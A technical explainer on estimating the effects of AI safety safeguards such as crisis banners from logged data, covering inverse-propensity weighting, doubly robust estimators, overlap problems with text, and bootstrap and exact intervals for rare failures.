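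Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, point out that AI systems select and generate content partly at random, so ordinary use produces many small experiments. To use them, a service must log at least one item that the user could have seen but did not, and the ratio of its probability to that of the item shown. A similar approach could work for safeguards. If a risk classifier is a language model that samples its verdict, it may flag a borderline message on one run and pass it on the next. A service that logged the probability of each verdict could compare borderline messages that were flagged with those that were passed, without deliberately withholding a banner. It would learn little about clear-cut cases, where the verdict rarely varies.

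Logging data with a policy that chooses uniformly among all actions can give unreliable estimates. In an example from *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), the new policy picks among the ten actions with the highest expected reward. Estimates from 1,000 rows of uniformly random choices were often extremely low or extremely high, presumably because the new policy would have made few of those choices. This matters little for a banner that is either on or off, but it would matter for a service testing a hundred wordings.

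### Weighting by the inverse of the propensity

Let π be the new safeguard policy, so that π(x) is the action it takes in context x. Inverse probability weighting keeps the rows in which the logged action agrees with π and divides each outcome by the probability of that action:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_i = \pi(X_i)\}}{p_i} \, Y_i$$

The indicator in the numerator is 1 if the logged action matches the one the new policy would take, and 0 otherwise. If a low-risk conversation had a 10% chance of getting a banner, each one that got it represents ten low-risk conversations.

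In the running example, the chance of a banner was 0.1 in low-risk conversations and 0.8 in high-risk ones. Weighting the logged cases of harm gives the same answers as comparing within risk groups:

- with the banner everywhere: (45 ÷ 0.1 + 800 ÷ 0.8) ÷ 100,000 = 1.45%
- with the banner nowhere: (810 ÷ 0.9 + 400 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 100,000 = 2.9%

The service can use the same log to evaluate a more selective policy. If the banner appeared in every high-risk conversation and no low-risk one, the estimate would be (810 ÷ 0.9 + 800 ÷ 0.8) ÷ 100,000 = 1.9%. The current policy produces 2.06%, so the service could reduce harm slightly while showing 10,000 banners instead of 17,000.

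If the new policy is itself random, the weight becomes the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the logged action:

$$w_i = \frac{\pi(A_i \mid X_i)}{p_i}$$

The method requires correct propensities, and the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action that the new one would take. There must also be no unmeasured confounding. This holds by design if the software assigned the safeguard at random with the logged probability, but it is an assumption if a classifier or a user made the choice and the analyst estimates p afterwards.

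On average the weights equal 1, but in any one sample their mean may come out at 0.95 or 1.05, and the estimate moves with it. The self-normalised form divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This usually makes the estimate much steadier, but it introduces a small bias that vanishes in large samples. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) found this method more effective in practice than capping large weights.

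The mean weight is also a check on the log. Suppose a later filter suppresses some banners, so that high-risk users see one 60% of the time while the log still lists a propensity of 0.8. For a policy that shows a banner in every conversation, the weights in high-risk conversations would then average 0.75 instead of 1. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), which uses logs of banner advertisements, proposes diagnostics that detect some systematic errors of this kind.

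Self-normalising can hide a gap in the log. If every high-risk conversation had a banner, an analyst estimating harm without banners would have only low-risk conversations to weight. Plain weighting would return 0.9%, as though no high-risk conversation would have ended in harm. The self-normalised estimate would be 1%, the low-risk rate applied to everybody. The true figure in the example is 2.9%. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) explains that once the new policy takes actions outside the logged range, the expected weight is no longer 1 and the self-normalised estimate stays biased however large the log. The analyst can detect the problem here from the mean weight, which is 0.9 instead of 1.

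### Matching logged actions to the new policy

*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes a method that uses no weights. It requires a log in which the system chose uniformly at random among K actions. The analyst goes through the log one event at a time and checks which action the new policy would take. If that action matches the logged one, the analyst keeps the event and its outcome. Otherwise the analyst discards the event and does not use it to update the new policy.

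Because the logged choice was uniform, every event has the same 1-in-K chance of being kept, whatever its context. The kept events therefore have the same distribution as events from a live run of the new policy, and their average outcome is an unbiased estimate of that policy's average outcome. Collecting T usable events takes KT logged events on average. The method also works for algorithms that learn as they run, provided they learn only from the kept events. Li and colleagues call the method replay, although it generates no new responses. They found that its estimates agreed closely with live tests on Yahoo's front page.

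A log with unequal propensities needs an extra step. Keeping every banner row in the running example would reproduce the misleading raw rate of 4.97%, because high-risk conversations were eight times as likely to get a banner. Randomly discarding seven-eighths of the high-risk banner rows gives high-risk and low-risk conversations the same 10% chance of being kept. That leaves 9,000 low-risk conversations with 45 cases of harm and about 1,000 high-risk ones with about 100, for an overall harm rate of 1.45%. This estimate is correct, but the method discards 7,000 informative rows that weighting would have used.

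Matching has another weakness when the world changes quickly. A news story may stay active for only a few hours, and an algorithm that receives one event in K has far fewer chances to learn about it than it would have live. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) calls this time acceleration and suggests it may be why an algorithm that ignored context won a competition scored by this method. The same problem would distort estimates for a content filter that keeps adapting to new slang, but not for one with fixed rules.

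### Predicting the missing outcomes

The direct method takes a different route. The analyst fits a model m̂(x, a) that predicts harm from the context and the action, then averages its predictions for the actions the new policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat m(X_i, \pi(X_i))$$

The formula doesn't use propensities, so no row can get an enormous weight. But the outcome model has to be accurate, including in contexts where the log has few examples of the action being evaluated.

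The doubly robust estimator starts from these predictions and uses the weighted rows to correct them:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \hat m(X_i, \pi(X_i)) + w_i \left( Y_i - \hat m(X_i, A_i) \right) \right]$$

The last bracket is the model's error on a logged row. If the model underestimates harm among unprotected high-risk users, the few such users in the log reveal the error, and the weights scale it up to all high-risk users.

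The table shows how errors in the propensity or the outcome model affect each method's estimate of the harm rate without any banners. The true rate is 2.9%. The wrong propensity puts the chance of no banner in high-risk conversations at 0.25 instead of 0.2. The wrong outcome model predicts a harm rate of 10.5% in those conversations instead of 20%.

| Method | Both right | Wrong propensity | Wrong outcome model | Both wrong |
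|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Self-normalised weighting | 2.9% | 2.55% | 2.9% | 2.55% |
| Direct method | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.95% | 1.95% |
| Doubly robust | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.71% |

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, derive the general pattern. Write m for the true expected outcome under the new policy's action, Δ for the outcome model's error and δ for the relative error in the propensity, 1 − p/p̂. The sizes of the biases are then:

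$$|\text{bias}_{\text{DM}}| = |E[\Delta]|, \quad |\text{bias}_{\text{IPW}}| = |E[m\,\delta]|, \quad |\text{bias}_{\text{DR}}| = |E[\Delta\,\delta]|$$

The doubly robust bias is a product of two errors, so it is zero if either error is zero and small if both are small. In the table's last column, δ is 0.2 and Δ is 9.5 percentage points for a tenth of conversations, so the shortfall is 0.2 × 9.5 × 0.1 = 0.19 points. The derivation assumes that the analyst fits both models on rows not used for the estimate, for instance by splitting the log.

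Dudík and colleagues tested the methods on nine public classification datasets. To imitate a log, they revealed the result for only one randomly chosen label in each case, and they repeated this 500 times. Since they knew the propensities exactly, weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased. The doubly robust estimates varied less because they apply large weights to the model's errors instead of to the outcomes. The direct method was badly biased because its linear model fitted the data poorly. A service that logs its propensities also knows them exactly, so it has good reason to prefer the doubly robust estimator.

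### Thin overlap

Suppose the banner had appeared in 99.9% of high-risk conversations. About ten of the 10,000 would lack it, and at a harm rate of 20%, about two of those would end in harm. Each of the ten has a weight of 1,000, so the estimated harm rate without banners is the correct 2.9% if two end in harm, but 0.9% if none do and 4.9% if four do. Positivity still holds, but the estimate depends almost entirely on the outcomes of these ten conversations.

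The effective sample size measures this concentration:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It equals the number of rows if all weights are the same and falls towards 1 as a single row comes to dominate. With the original propensities, the 83,000 rows without a banner have an effective sample size of about 66,700. With the 99.9% rule, about 81,000 such rows have an effective sample size of 990. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* follows a recommendation by the statistician Art Owen to reject an estimate if this number is below 1% of the log. Here 990 out of 100,000 rows falls just short. (Intervals based on a normal distribution can also fail badly with such weights.)

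Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it. With a cap of 100, the two cases of harm would represent 200 cases instead of 2,000, and estimated harm without banners would drop to 1.1%. That is below the 1.45% with banners everywhere, so the analyst would conclude that banners cause harm.

Trimming removes the rows with extreme propensities. A common rule keeps only propensities between 0.1 and 0.9 (Matsouaka and Zhou, 2020, *Causal inference in absence of positivity*). Under the 99.9% rule, this discards every high-risk conversation. The remaining rows give a precise estimate of the banner's effect on low-risk conversations, a fall of half a percentage point. Matsouaka and Zhou warn that analysts often choose such cut-offs arbitrarily, so they could pick the one that gives the result they want.

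Overlap weights avoid a sharp cut-off by weighting each protected conversation by its probability of not being protected, and each unprotected one by its probability of being protected. A context with propensity e therefore counts in proportion to e(1 − e), which is greatest at e = 0.5 and approaches zero as e nears 0 or 1. With the original propensities, the banner's estimated effect is a fall of 2.07 percentage points, compared with 1.45 for the ATE and 4.97 for the ATT. All three numbers are correct, but they average over different mixtures of low- and high-risk conversations. With the 99.9% rule, the overlap-weighted effect shrinks to 0.51 points because high-risk conversations get almost no weight.

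Matsouaka and Zhou argue that this shift is often welcome in medicine, since the overlap population consists of patients for whom doctors are unsure which treatment is better. They see little value in estimating what would happen if patients with an obvious need went untreated. The argument is weaker for crisis banners. A company may show them to nearly all high-risk users out of caution, without good evidence that they work, and those users are the ones for whom it most wants to know the banners' effect.

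The change of population also matters when checking a log-based estimate against an experiment. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) applies the propensity model from its observational data to the experimental sample and trims both samples to the range of propensity scores they share. Otherwise, the two estimates might differ merely because they describe different users.

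### Why text makes overlap harder

Frauen and colleagues leave open whether a prompt and its logged context are enough to remove confounding when a service routes queries between models. An analyst may want to adjust for the full text of a conversation, not just its risk label, in case some phrase influenced both the safeguard and the outcome.

Many estimators require strict overlap, meaning that every propensity lies between some η and 1 − η. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that under strict overlap, no classifier can predict from the context who got the treatment with accuracy above 1 − η. But long texts contain many weak clues, which together may predict the treatment almost perfectly. The paper also shows that as the number of features grows, strict overlap forces the average difference between the protected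 and unprotected groups towards zero, unless the features are highly correlated with one another.

Trimming then discards most of the rows, because the share with propensities between η and 1 − η is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by η. If a model can predict from the text with 99% accuracy which conversations had a banner, at most 10% of them have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9.

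D'Amour and colleagues also describe an exception that matters for safeguards. If the treatment depends on the context only through some summary, overlap in that summary is enough. Suppose software shows the banner with probability 0.8 whenever a risk score is high. Then the full text cannot predict the banner better than the score does, and adjusting for the logged propensity removes the confounding. An analyst who instead trains a flexible model on the full text may fit chance patterns and estimate extreme propensities that the software never used. Features that affect only the treatment, such as the random number that put a user in the rollout, should also stay out of the model because they destroy overlap without removing any confounding.

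Sometimes the treatment is a property of the text. In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) ask how an email's politeness affects the time until a reply. The email's topic may influence both its tone and the reply time, so the analyst wants to adjust for the text. But the full text also reveals whether the email is polite, so every propensity is 0 or 1. The same problem would arise in estimating whether users are less likely to rephrase a dangerous request after a gentle refusal than after a blunt one.

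Their remedy is to adjust for a compressed version of the text. They first train a language model to predict each text's outcome twice, once as if the text were polite and once as if it were rude. These two predictions keep the information that matters for the outcome and can discard wording that reveals only politeness. They then estimate the propensity from the two predictions alone and use it in a doubly robust estimator. In their experiments, this estimator had much less bias than one that relied only on the outcome predictions, which produced confidence intervals that almost never contained the true effect.

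The method assumes that the text contains every common cause of the safeguard and the outcome, and that readers perceive the tone the writer intended. It also requires that texts that are similar after compression include some with the safeguard and some without. It therefore cannot estimate the effect of a banner that always appears above a risk-score threshold, because the score also predicts harm and compression must keep it.

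### When the action is a whole response

A banner safeguard has two possible actions, and a propensity of 0.1 gives a weight of at most 10. If the safeguard is a retrained model, the action is the entire response. The weight is the probability that the new model would write the logged response, divided by the probability that the old model would. Each of these is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model generates one at a time. If the new model gives every token in a 200-token response a 5% higher probability than the old model did, the weight is about 17,000. If every token's probability is 5% lower, the weight is about 0.00004.

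Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested whether weighting can work under these conditions. They took 4,961 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and generated responses with five configurations:

- Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, which played the role of the logged system
- the same model and prompt with a different random seed, called the clone
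- the same model with a different system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a version that gave deliberately unhelpful answers

GPT-5 scored every response, and the study treated its average score for each configuration as the true value. GPT-4.1 nano, a much cheaper model, was the routine grader. The study compared 13 estimators across different sample sizes and different shares of prompts with GPT-5 scores, using 50 random seeds for each combination, and counted how often each estimator ranked a pair of configurations correctly.

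Self-normalised weighting ordered 38% of pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Landesberg and Narayan then stabilised the weights by making them a smoother function of the grader's score. This raised the effective sample size above 80% of the log for every configuration, but ranking accuracy reached only 47%. Generating fresh responses with each configuration and scoring them with a calibrated grader gave 94% accuracy.

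| Configuration compared with the log | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, stabilised | Logged responses typical of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

Smoothing makes the weights more even, but it cannot add responses that the old model never wrote. To show why this matters, Landesberg and Narayan derive a lower limit on the standard error of any estimate based on weighted outcomes:

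$$\text{SE} \ge \frac{\sigma \, \alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}} \sqrt{1 + \chi^2}$$

The formula uses a region of responses typical of the new model, defined as those whose average token surprisal under that model is at or below the 90th percentile for its own responses. The share of the new model's responses in the region, α, is therefore 0.9. The share of logged responses in the region is β, and σ is the lowest level of outcome noise there. The χ² term measures how much the two models' response distributions differ within the region. The limit doubles if β falls by a factor of four.

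Their rule is to distrust a log if β is below 70%, and only the clone passes. They set the threshold for about 5,000 rows and a difference of 0.02 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, so a lower β could in principle be acceptable with a larger log. But they estimate that limited coverage inflated standard errors by a factor of 24 to 61 for the other three configurations, and offsetting even a 24-fold increase takes 576 times as many rows. Of those three, the system-prompt change had the highest β but also the largest inflation. Low coverage alone cannot explain that, so the mismatch within the typical region was probably severe. A log that passes the 70% rule may therefore still not give a usable estimate.

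Faulty probabilities also contributed to the failure. The clone was the same model as the logged one, so its weights should all have been 1 and its effective sample size 100%, but the effective sample size was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan obtained the probabilities through an outside provider's interface and could not separate the effect of these errors from that of poor coverage. A company that runs its own models could record the probabilities more reliably, but poor coverage would remain.

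Four of the ten pairs behind the 94% figure included the deliberately unhelpful configuration, which should be easy to rank. Generating fresh responses reached 91% even without calibration, so it accounted for most of the advantage over weighting. The study used GPT-5's judgments as ground truth, and these may differ from the effect on users.

Calibration mattered for absolute scores. It uses a small sample with expensive labels to learn how to convert grader scores into estimates of those labels, and a further sample from each new model to check that the conversion still holds. The check failed for the unhelpful model, whose quality the calibrated grader overestimated by 0.31. A safeguard evaluation could fail in the same way if a new model learned to write harmful answers in a reassuring tone.

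Adding the weighted log to the fresh responses in a doubly robust estimator did not help. The combined estimator put 94.1% of pairs in the right order, compared with 94.4% for fresh responses alone. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) similarly notes that predicting outcomes becomes attractive in recommendation systems with many possible actions, because the weights vary too much. For language-model agents, which take many steps and see the result of each, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a simulator of the environment instead of calculating weights. Any error in the simulator carries over into the estimate.

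### Weighting a small set of decisions

Weighting remains practical if the language model stays the same and the new policy changes only a few discrete decisions around it. Ozolcer and Bae (2025) used weighting in this way in a pilot with seven students, reported in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*. At each turn, a health coach built on a language model could search the web, run code, send an email or use no tool, and could answer concisely or in detail. These options give eight combinations, far fewer than the number of possible responses.

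Ozolcer and Bae's log held 350 turns, 280 of them rated by users, but did not record propensities. They estimated the propensities with classifiers and capped the weights at 50. They used self-normalised weighting for a score based mainly on whether tools worked, and a doubly robust estimator for user ratings, with a correction for unrated turns. Always using a tool had the highest combined score, 0.30 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.52), compared with 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.20) for never using one.

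However, always using tools lowered both the tool-based score and satisfaction for people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. A policy that looks best on average can therefore harm some users, just as a banner could help most people in distress but alienate a few.

The pilot is too small to establish either result. Its seven users fell into four groups, so at least one group contained a single person. The overall ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. Always using a tool had the lowest tool-based score of the four policies tested and slightly lower satisfaction than never using one. It came first only after the researchers weighted the components differently for users with low and high health literacy. The analysis also treats each turn separately, so it would not detect that a policy that pleases users now tires them ten turns later.

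### Logs without propensities

A large service may be unable to define a propensity. In advertising, a ranking model proposes an ad, but auctions, audience targeting and business rules then determine what the user sees. A chat service with several filters and manual overrides has the same problem. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for ad ranking at Meta.

Malmir and colleagues first run each candidate policy on logged contexts and record which ads it would have chosen. They then train a classifier to predict which policy produced a given pairing of user and ad. If the classifier gives a pairing a 60% chance of coming from one candidate and a 20% chance of coming from the logged system, that pairing is three times as common under the candidate. They use these ratios as weights in training a model that predicts clicks, which makes the model more accurate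 for the ads the candidates would show. They can then apply the direct method, or add a doubly robust correction using the same ratios.

In simulations with little overlap, weighting outcomes alone picked the best candidate in 60% of trials. The direct method picked it in 67% of trials with ordinary training and 81% with weighted training, and adding the doubly robust correction to the weighted version raised this to 90%. With good overlap, all the direct and doubly robust methods picked the best candidate in at least 90% of trials.

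Finding the best candidate was harder on real traffic. Each of five candidates had served users in a live test, so the researchers knew its actual click rate. The weighted doubly robust method found the best candidate in 44% of random subsamples, compared with 20% for guessing. Its estimates of the click rates were off by only about 2% on average, but the candidates were nearly tied. In the weighted direct method's estimates, the top two differed by 0.15% on average and swapped places in 24 of 50 subsamples. The company could use the log to estimate roughly how well each candidate would do, but it needed a live test to choose between them.

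Malmir and colleagues also propose a rule for when to run such a test. They calculate each candidate's cold-start mass, which is the share of its choices that the classifier rates as very unlikely to come from the logged system. With unlimited data, the loss from picking the wrong candidate is at most twice the largest cold-start mass, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the rule, evaluators rely on the log if that limit is acceptable. The rule is very cautious: in the simulations with good overlap, the average cold-start mass was 12%, which implies a limit of at least 0.24, while the weighted direct method's actual loss was below 0.0001. For a safeguard that changes harm by only one or two percentage points, such a loose limit would require a live experiment for almost every decision.

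## Bootstrap intervals for safeguard effects

Even with correct weights, an estimated safeguard effect depends on which conversations happened to be logged. Another month with the same users, classifier and banner would give a slightly different number. An analyst can use the bootstrap to estimate how much this number would vary.

A bootstrap measures sampling error but does not remove bias. Suppose the log in the running example wrongly records that high-risk conversations had a 25% chance of going without a banner, when the true chance was 20%. The weighted estimate of harm without banners is then 2.5% instead of 2.9%, with a bootstrap interval of about 2.3% to 2.7%. Ten times as many conversations would narrow the interval to about 2.45% to 2.55% without correcting the bias.

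### The algorithm for a weighted effect

For a log of n conversations, the steps are:

1. Draw n rows with replacement, keeping each row's context, safeguard and outcome together.
2. Refit the propensity model on the drawn rows.
3. Use the new propensities to estimate the harm rate with the banner everywhere and with the banner nowhere, and subtract.
4. Repeat the first three steps, say, 2,000 times.
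5. Sort the 2,000 differences and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

In the running example, the estimated effect is a fall of 1.45 percentage points, and the percentile interval runs from about 1.21 to 1.69 points.

The second step is easy to skip. An analyst who reuses the original fitted propensities in every resample gets an interval about 7% too wide in this example. Some resamples contain more unprotected high-risk conversations than the log does. A refitted model gives each of them less weight, which offsets the surplus, but fixed weights let it through to the estimate. In other problems, fixing the propensities can make the interval too narrow instead. (If the original estimate used probabilities that the service logged, these are part of each row and need no refitting.)

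*Bootstrap Inference for Quantile Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments with Matched Pairs* (2020) applies the same principle to experiments that treat one member of each matched pair. The paper's weighted bootstrap re-estimates the propensity in every bootstrap sample, even though the estimate is always close to one half in such experiments. Other choices that depend on the data, such as a cap on the weights, should also be recomputed in every bootstrap sample.

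### Drawing users instead of conversations

The algorithm above assumes that rows are independent, but conversations from the same person usually resemble one another. Suppose the 2,000 unprotected high-risk conversations came from 200 users with ten each, and that 40 of these users came to harm in every conversation and the other 160 in none. Drawing individual conversations gives an interval of about 18.2% to 21.8% for the harm rate, which is too narrow because there are only 200 independent observations. Drawing users, each with all ten of their conversations, gives about 14.5% to 25.5%.

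Real users are less consistent than this. If each has m conversations, and outcomes within a user have correlation ρ, the standard error of a harm rate grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If each user has ten conversations and the correlation between them is 0.2, resampling conversations individually makes the interval too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. The problem is most serious when a service switches the banner on or off for whole accounts. If the same person has conversations with and without the banner, some of that person's peculiarities cancel out in the comparison. Resampling whole users handles both cases, provided the log has a user identifier.

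Williams and colleagues calculate their error bars as if every sampled turn were independent. This is probably a minor problem for a service as large as ChatGPT, because few sampled turns are likely to share a user, although one persistent user could supply several of the flagged turns. It would matter more for an app with a few thousand regular users.

Resampling users also shows how little information some studies contain. The health-coaching pilot had seven students, so there are only 1,716 different ways to draw seven users with replacement, ignoring order, and any given student is missing from about a third of the resamples. Logging more turns from the same students cannot make up for having so few of them.

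### Including the grader's errors

If a model labels the outcomes, its mistakes add uncertainty that a larger log does not reduce. Let s be the share of harmful conversations that the grader flags and f the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. If it flags a share q of the log, the true harm rate r is

$$r = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose human reviewers have labelled 100 harmful and 400 harmless conversations, and the grader flags 80 of the harmful ones and 8 of the harmless ones. Its sensitivity s is then 0.8 and its false positive rate f is 0.02. If it flags 5% of a log of 100,000 conversations, the corrected harm rate is 3.8%. Resampling only the log gives an interval of about 3.7% to 4.0%.

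To account for uncertainty in the grader's error rates, the analyst also resamples the human-labelled conversations in each round, recalculates s and f, and uses the new values in the correction. The interval widens to roughly 2% to 5.5%. Most of the extra width comes from f, which is estimated from only eight false alarms, so labelling more harmless conversations would narrow the interval more than enlarging the log. Intervals that ignore this kind of uncertainty can be badly wrong. In Landesberg and Narayan's comparison of estimators, intervals based on raw grader scores contained the true value 0% of the time, against about 95% for intervals that allowed for calibration error.

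When an analyst compares harm with and without a banner, false alarms cancel out if the grader makes them equally often in both groups. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by s − f, or 0.78 in this example. But a safeguard can change the grader's error rates, for example by adding hotline numbers that make the grader more likely to rate a response as safe. The analyst therefore needs human labels from both groups to estimate s and f separately for each.

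A bootstrap interval can be too narrow when the validation set has few positive cases, as in the Ash audit. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians label a random 600 of the 20,000 conversations without seeing the grader's verdicts, which covered some of the conversations that the main review left unread. Six contained signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and the grader had flagged all six. Because the sample contains no missed cases, no resample can contain one either, and the bootstrap interval for recall runs from 100% to 100%. An exact binomial interval runs from 54.1% to 100%.

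Dividing the audit's three known failures by 54.1% gives about 5.5, which Stamatis and colleagues report as the upper end of their adjusted count. The calculation assumes that the grader detects failures as easily as it detected those six cases, but conversations that one detector misses may well be harder for another to catch. It also ignores chance variation in the count of three.

### Intervals for rare failures

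If an analyst bootstraps a log of 20,000 conversations that includes three failed ones, the number of failures in each resample is almost exactly Poisson with a mean of three. About 5% of resamples contain no failures, so the 95% percentile interval runs from 0 to 7 failures. The lower end is impossible, because the observed failures rule out a rate of zero.

An exact Poisson interval instead contains the average counts that are compatible with observing three failures. If the true average were below about 0.6, three or more failures would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were above about 8.8, three or fewer would occur less than 2.5% of the time. The interval is therefore 0.6 to 8.8 failures per 20,000 conversations.

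If a log contains no failures, every resample also contains none, and the bootstrap interval has zero width. If the true average is one failure per log, about 37% of logs will contain none, and their intervals will exclude the true rate. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true rate in only about 63% of studies.

| Failures in the log | Percentile bootstrap | Exact Poisson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
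| 3 | 0 to 7 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 0.8 to 8.0 |
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 2.5 |

Stamatis and colleagues use the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at three divided by the number of cases examined. None of the 600 randomly chosen conversations was a failure, so their upper limit on the failure rate is 0.5%. (The rule gives 3 where the table has 3.7 because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side.)

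Jeffreys smoothing, which gives the last column, adds half an event and half a non-event to the data. For K events in N conversations, the estimated rate is

$$\frac{K + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N + 1}$$

The smoothed rate is the mean of a Beta(K + ½, N − K + ½) distribution, whose percentiles give the interval. Williams and colleagues smooth their rates because they compare predicted and actual rates as a ratio, which is meaningless if either is zero. They chose this method over Laplace smoothing, which adds a whole event and a whole non-event, because it alters the data less.

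Smoothing adds no information. One baseline relates each model's results on difficult test prompts to its misbehaviour in real use. For extremist content, none of the three earlier models gave an unsafe reply to the test prompts. Their smoothed rates therefore depend only on the number of prompts and cannot be used to tell whether one model was safer than another.

The upper bound on a failure rate has to be looser when the kind of failure is unknown. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 turns from GPT-5.4 and found no new type of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would notice any type with at least ten examples, allowed for up to ten such types, and limited the chance of missing any of them to 5%. On those assumptions, the result rules out only new types that occur more often than about once in 35,000 turns, or 20 times in the sample. The assumption about what the audit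 would notice is little tested, because they found only one new type of misbehaviour across the releases they studied.

Comparisons between two groups are just as vulnerable. Suppose a service randomly assigns 20,000 people to see a banner and 20,000 others not to see it, then records no serious harm in the first group and three cases in the second. The estimated reduction in harm is 100% in every resample that contains any harm. But even if the banner had no effect, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three cases fell in the group that didn't see it.

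### When ten conversations carry the estimate

Large weights can cause the same failure in a log with thousands of harmful conversations. In the version of the running example where 99.9% of high-risk conversations get the banner, ten do not, and each of those has a weight of 1,000. The true harm rate without a banner is 20%, so the chance that none of the ten ends in harm is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

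In that case every resample repeats the false zero. The estimated harm rate without banners is 0.9%, all of it from low-risk conversations, and the bootstrap interval is about 0.84% to 0.96%. The true rate is 2.9%. The harm rate with banners everywhere is 1.45%, so the analyst would conclude that banners raise harm by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, although they lower it by 1.45 points.

If two of the ten had ended in harm, the interval would run from 0.9% to about 6%, which is wide but reflects the uncertainty. The bootstrap interval is therefore narrowest when the log is most misleading. It is better to calculate an exact interval within the high-risk group. Seeing no harm in ten conversations is compatible with a harm rate of up to 31%, so overall harm without banners lies between about 0.9% and 4.0%. This range includes the true rate and shows that the log does not contain enough data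 to determine whether the banner helps.

The number of unprotected conversations also varies by chance. Karapakula (2023), in *Stable Probability Weighting*, warns that treating this number as fixed may understate the uncertainty. Drawing whole rows avoids this mistake because it lets the number vary, from about four to 17 in most resamples of a log with ten. Karapakula also retells Debabrata Basu's story of a circus statistician who estimates the total weight of the elephants by dividing one animal's weight by an extreme probability of choosing it, and is fired.

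### Weights with infinite variance

In the banner example no weight exceeds 1,000, so a large enough log would solve the problem. This is not guaranteed if propensities vary continuously and can come arbitrarily close to zero. Ma and Wang (2019), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, describe how common small propensities are with a tail index γ:

$$P(e(X) \le x) \approx c\,x^{\gamma - 1} \quad \text{for small } x$$

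Here e(X) is the probability of the action whose outcome the analyst wants to average, such as showing no banner. When γ = 2, propensities are spread roughly evenly near zero. When γ is below 2, the weighted estimate has infinite variance. With γ = 1.5, a weight 100 times larger is 1,000 times rarer among the unprotected rows, but it contributes 10,000 times as much to the variance.

In most problems, each row's share of the total shrinks towards zero as the log grows. When the few heaviest rows instead keep a substantial share, the ordinary bootstrap fails even with unlimited data. Any particular row is missing from about 37% of resamples, appears once in another 37% and appears at least twice in the rest. Each resample's estimate therefore depends heavily on how many times it includes the log's heaviest row. Resamples contain only rows from this log, so they can't reflect the possibility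 that another log would have a row twice as heavy.

Ma and Wang use subsampling instead. They draw m of the log's n rows without replacement, with m much smaller than n, and repeat the whole analysis on them, including fitting the propensity model. They suggest m = n / log n, which is about 8,700 rows for a log of 100,000. Each subsample is itself a sample from the same population, and the row with the largest weight appears in fewer than one in ten subsamples.

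Smaller samples vary more, so the results need rescaling, but the correct scale depends on the unknown γ. With γ = 1.5, halving the error takes about eight times as much data instead of the usual four. Ma and Wang avoid having to estimate γ by dividing each subsample's error by its own standard error:

$$T^* = \frac{\hat\theta^*_m - \hat\theta_n}{S^*_m / \sqrt{m}}$$

Here θ̂ is the estimate and S the standard deviation of the weighted outcomes, and an asterisk marks values from a subsample. The 95% interval uses the percentiles q of T*:

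$$\left[\hat\theta_n - q_{0.975}\frac{S_n}{\sqrt n},\;\; \hat\theta_n - q_{0.025}\frac{S_n}{\sqrt n}\right]$$

The interval can be lopsided, as it was when Ma and Wang reanalysed a 1970s job training programme. They compared 185 participants with 1,157 people from a general survey, some of whom had propensities very close to 1. Without trimming, the estimated gain in yearly earnings was $1,451, with an interval from a loss of $1,763 to a gain of $2,739. In a randomised experiment, the estimated gain had been $1,794. Conventional intervals were too narrow and changed considerably with the trimming threshold.

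The full method also corrects for trimming. It fits a curve to the outcomes of rows with small propensities and uses the curve to estimate the average outcome of the trimmed rows. In the job training data, this correction kept the estimates stable and close to the experimental result across a range of trimming thresholds.

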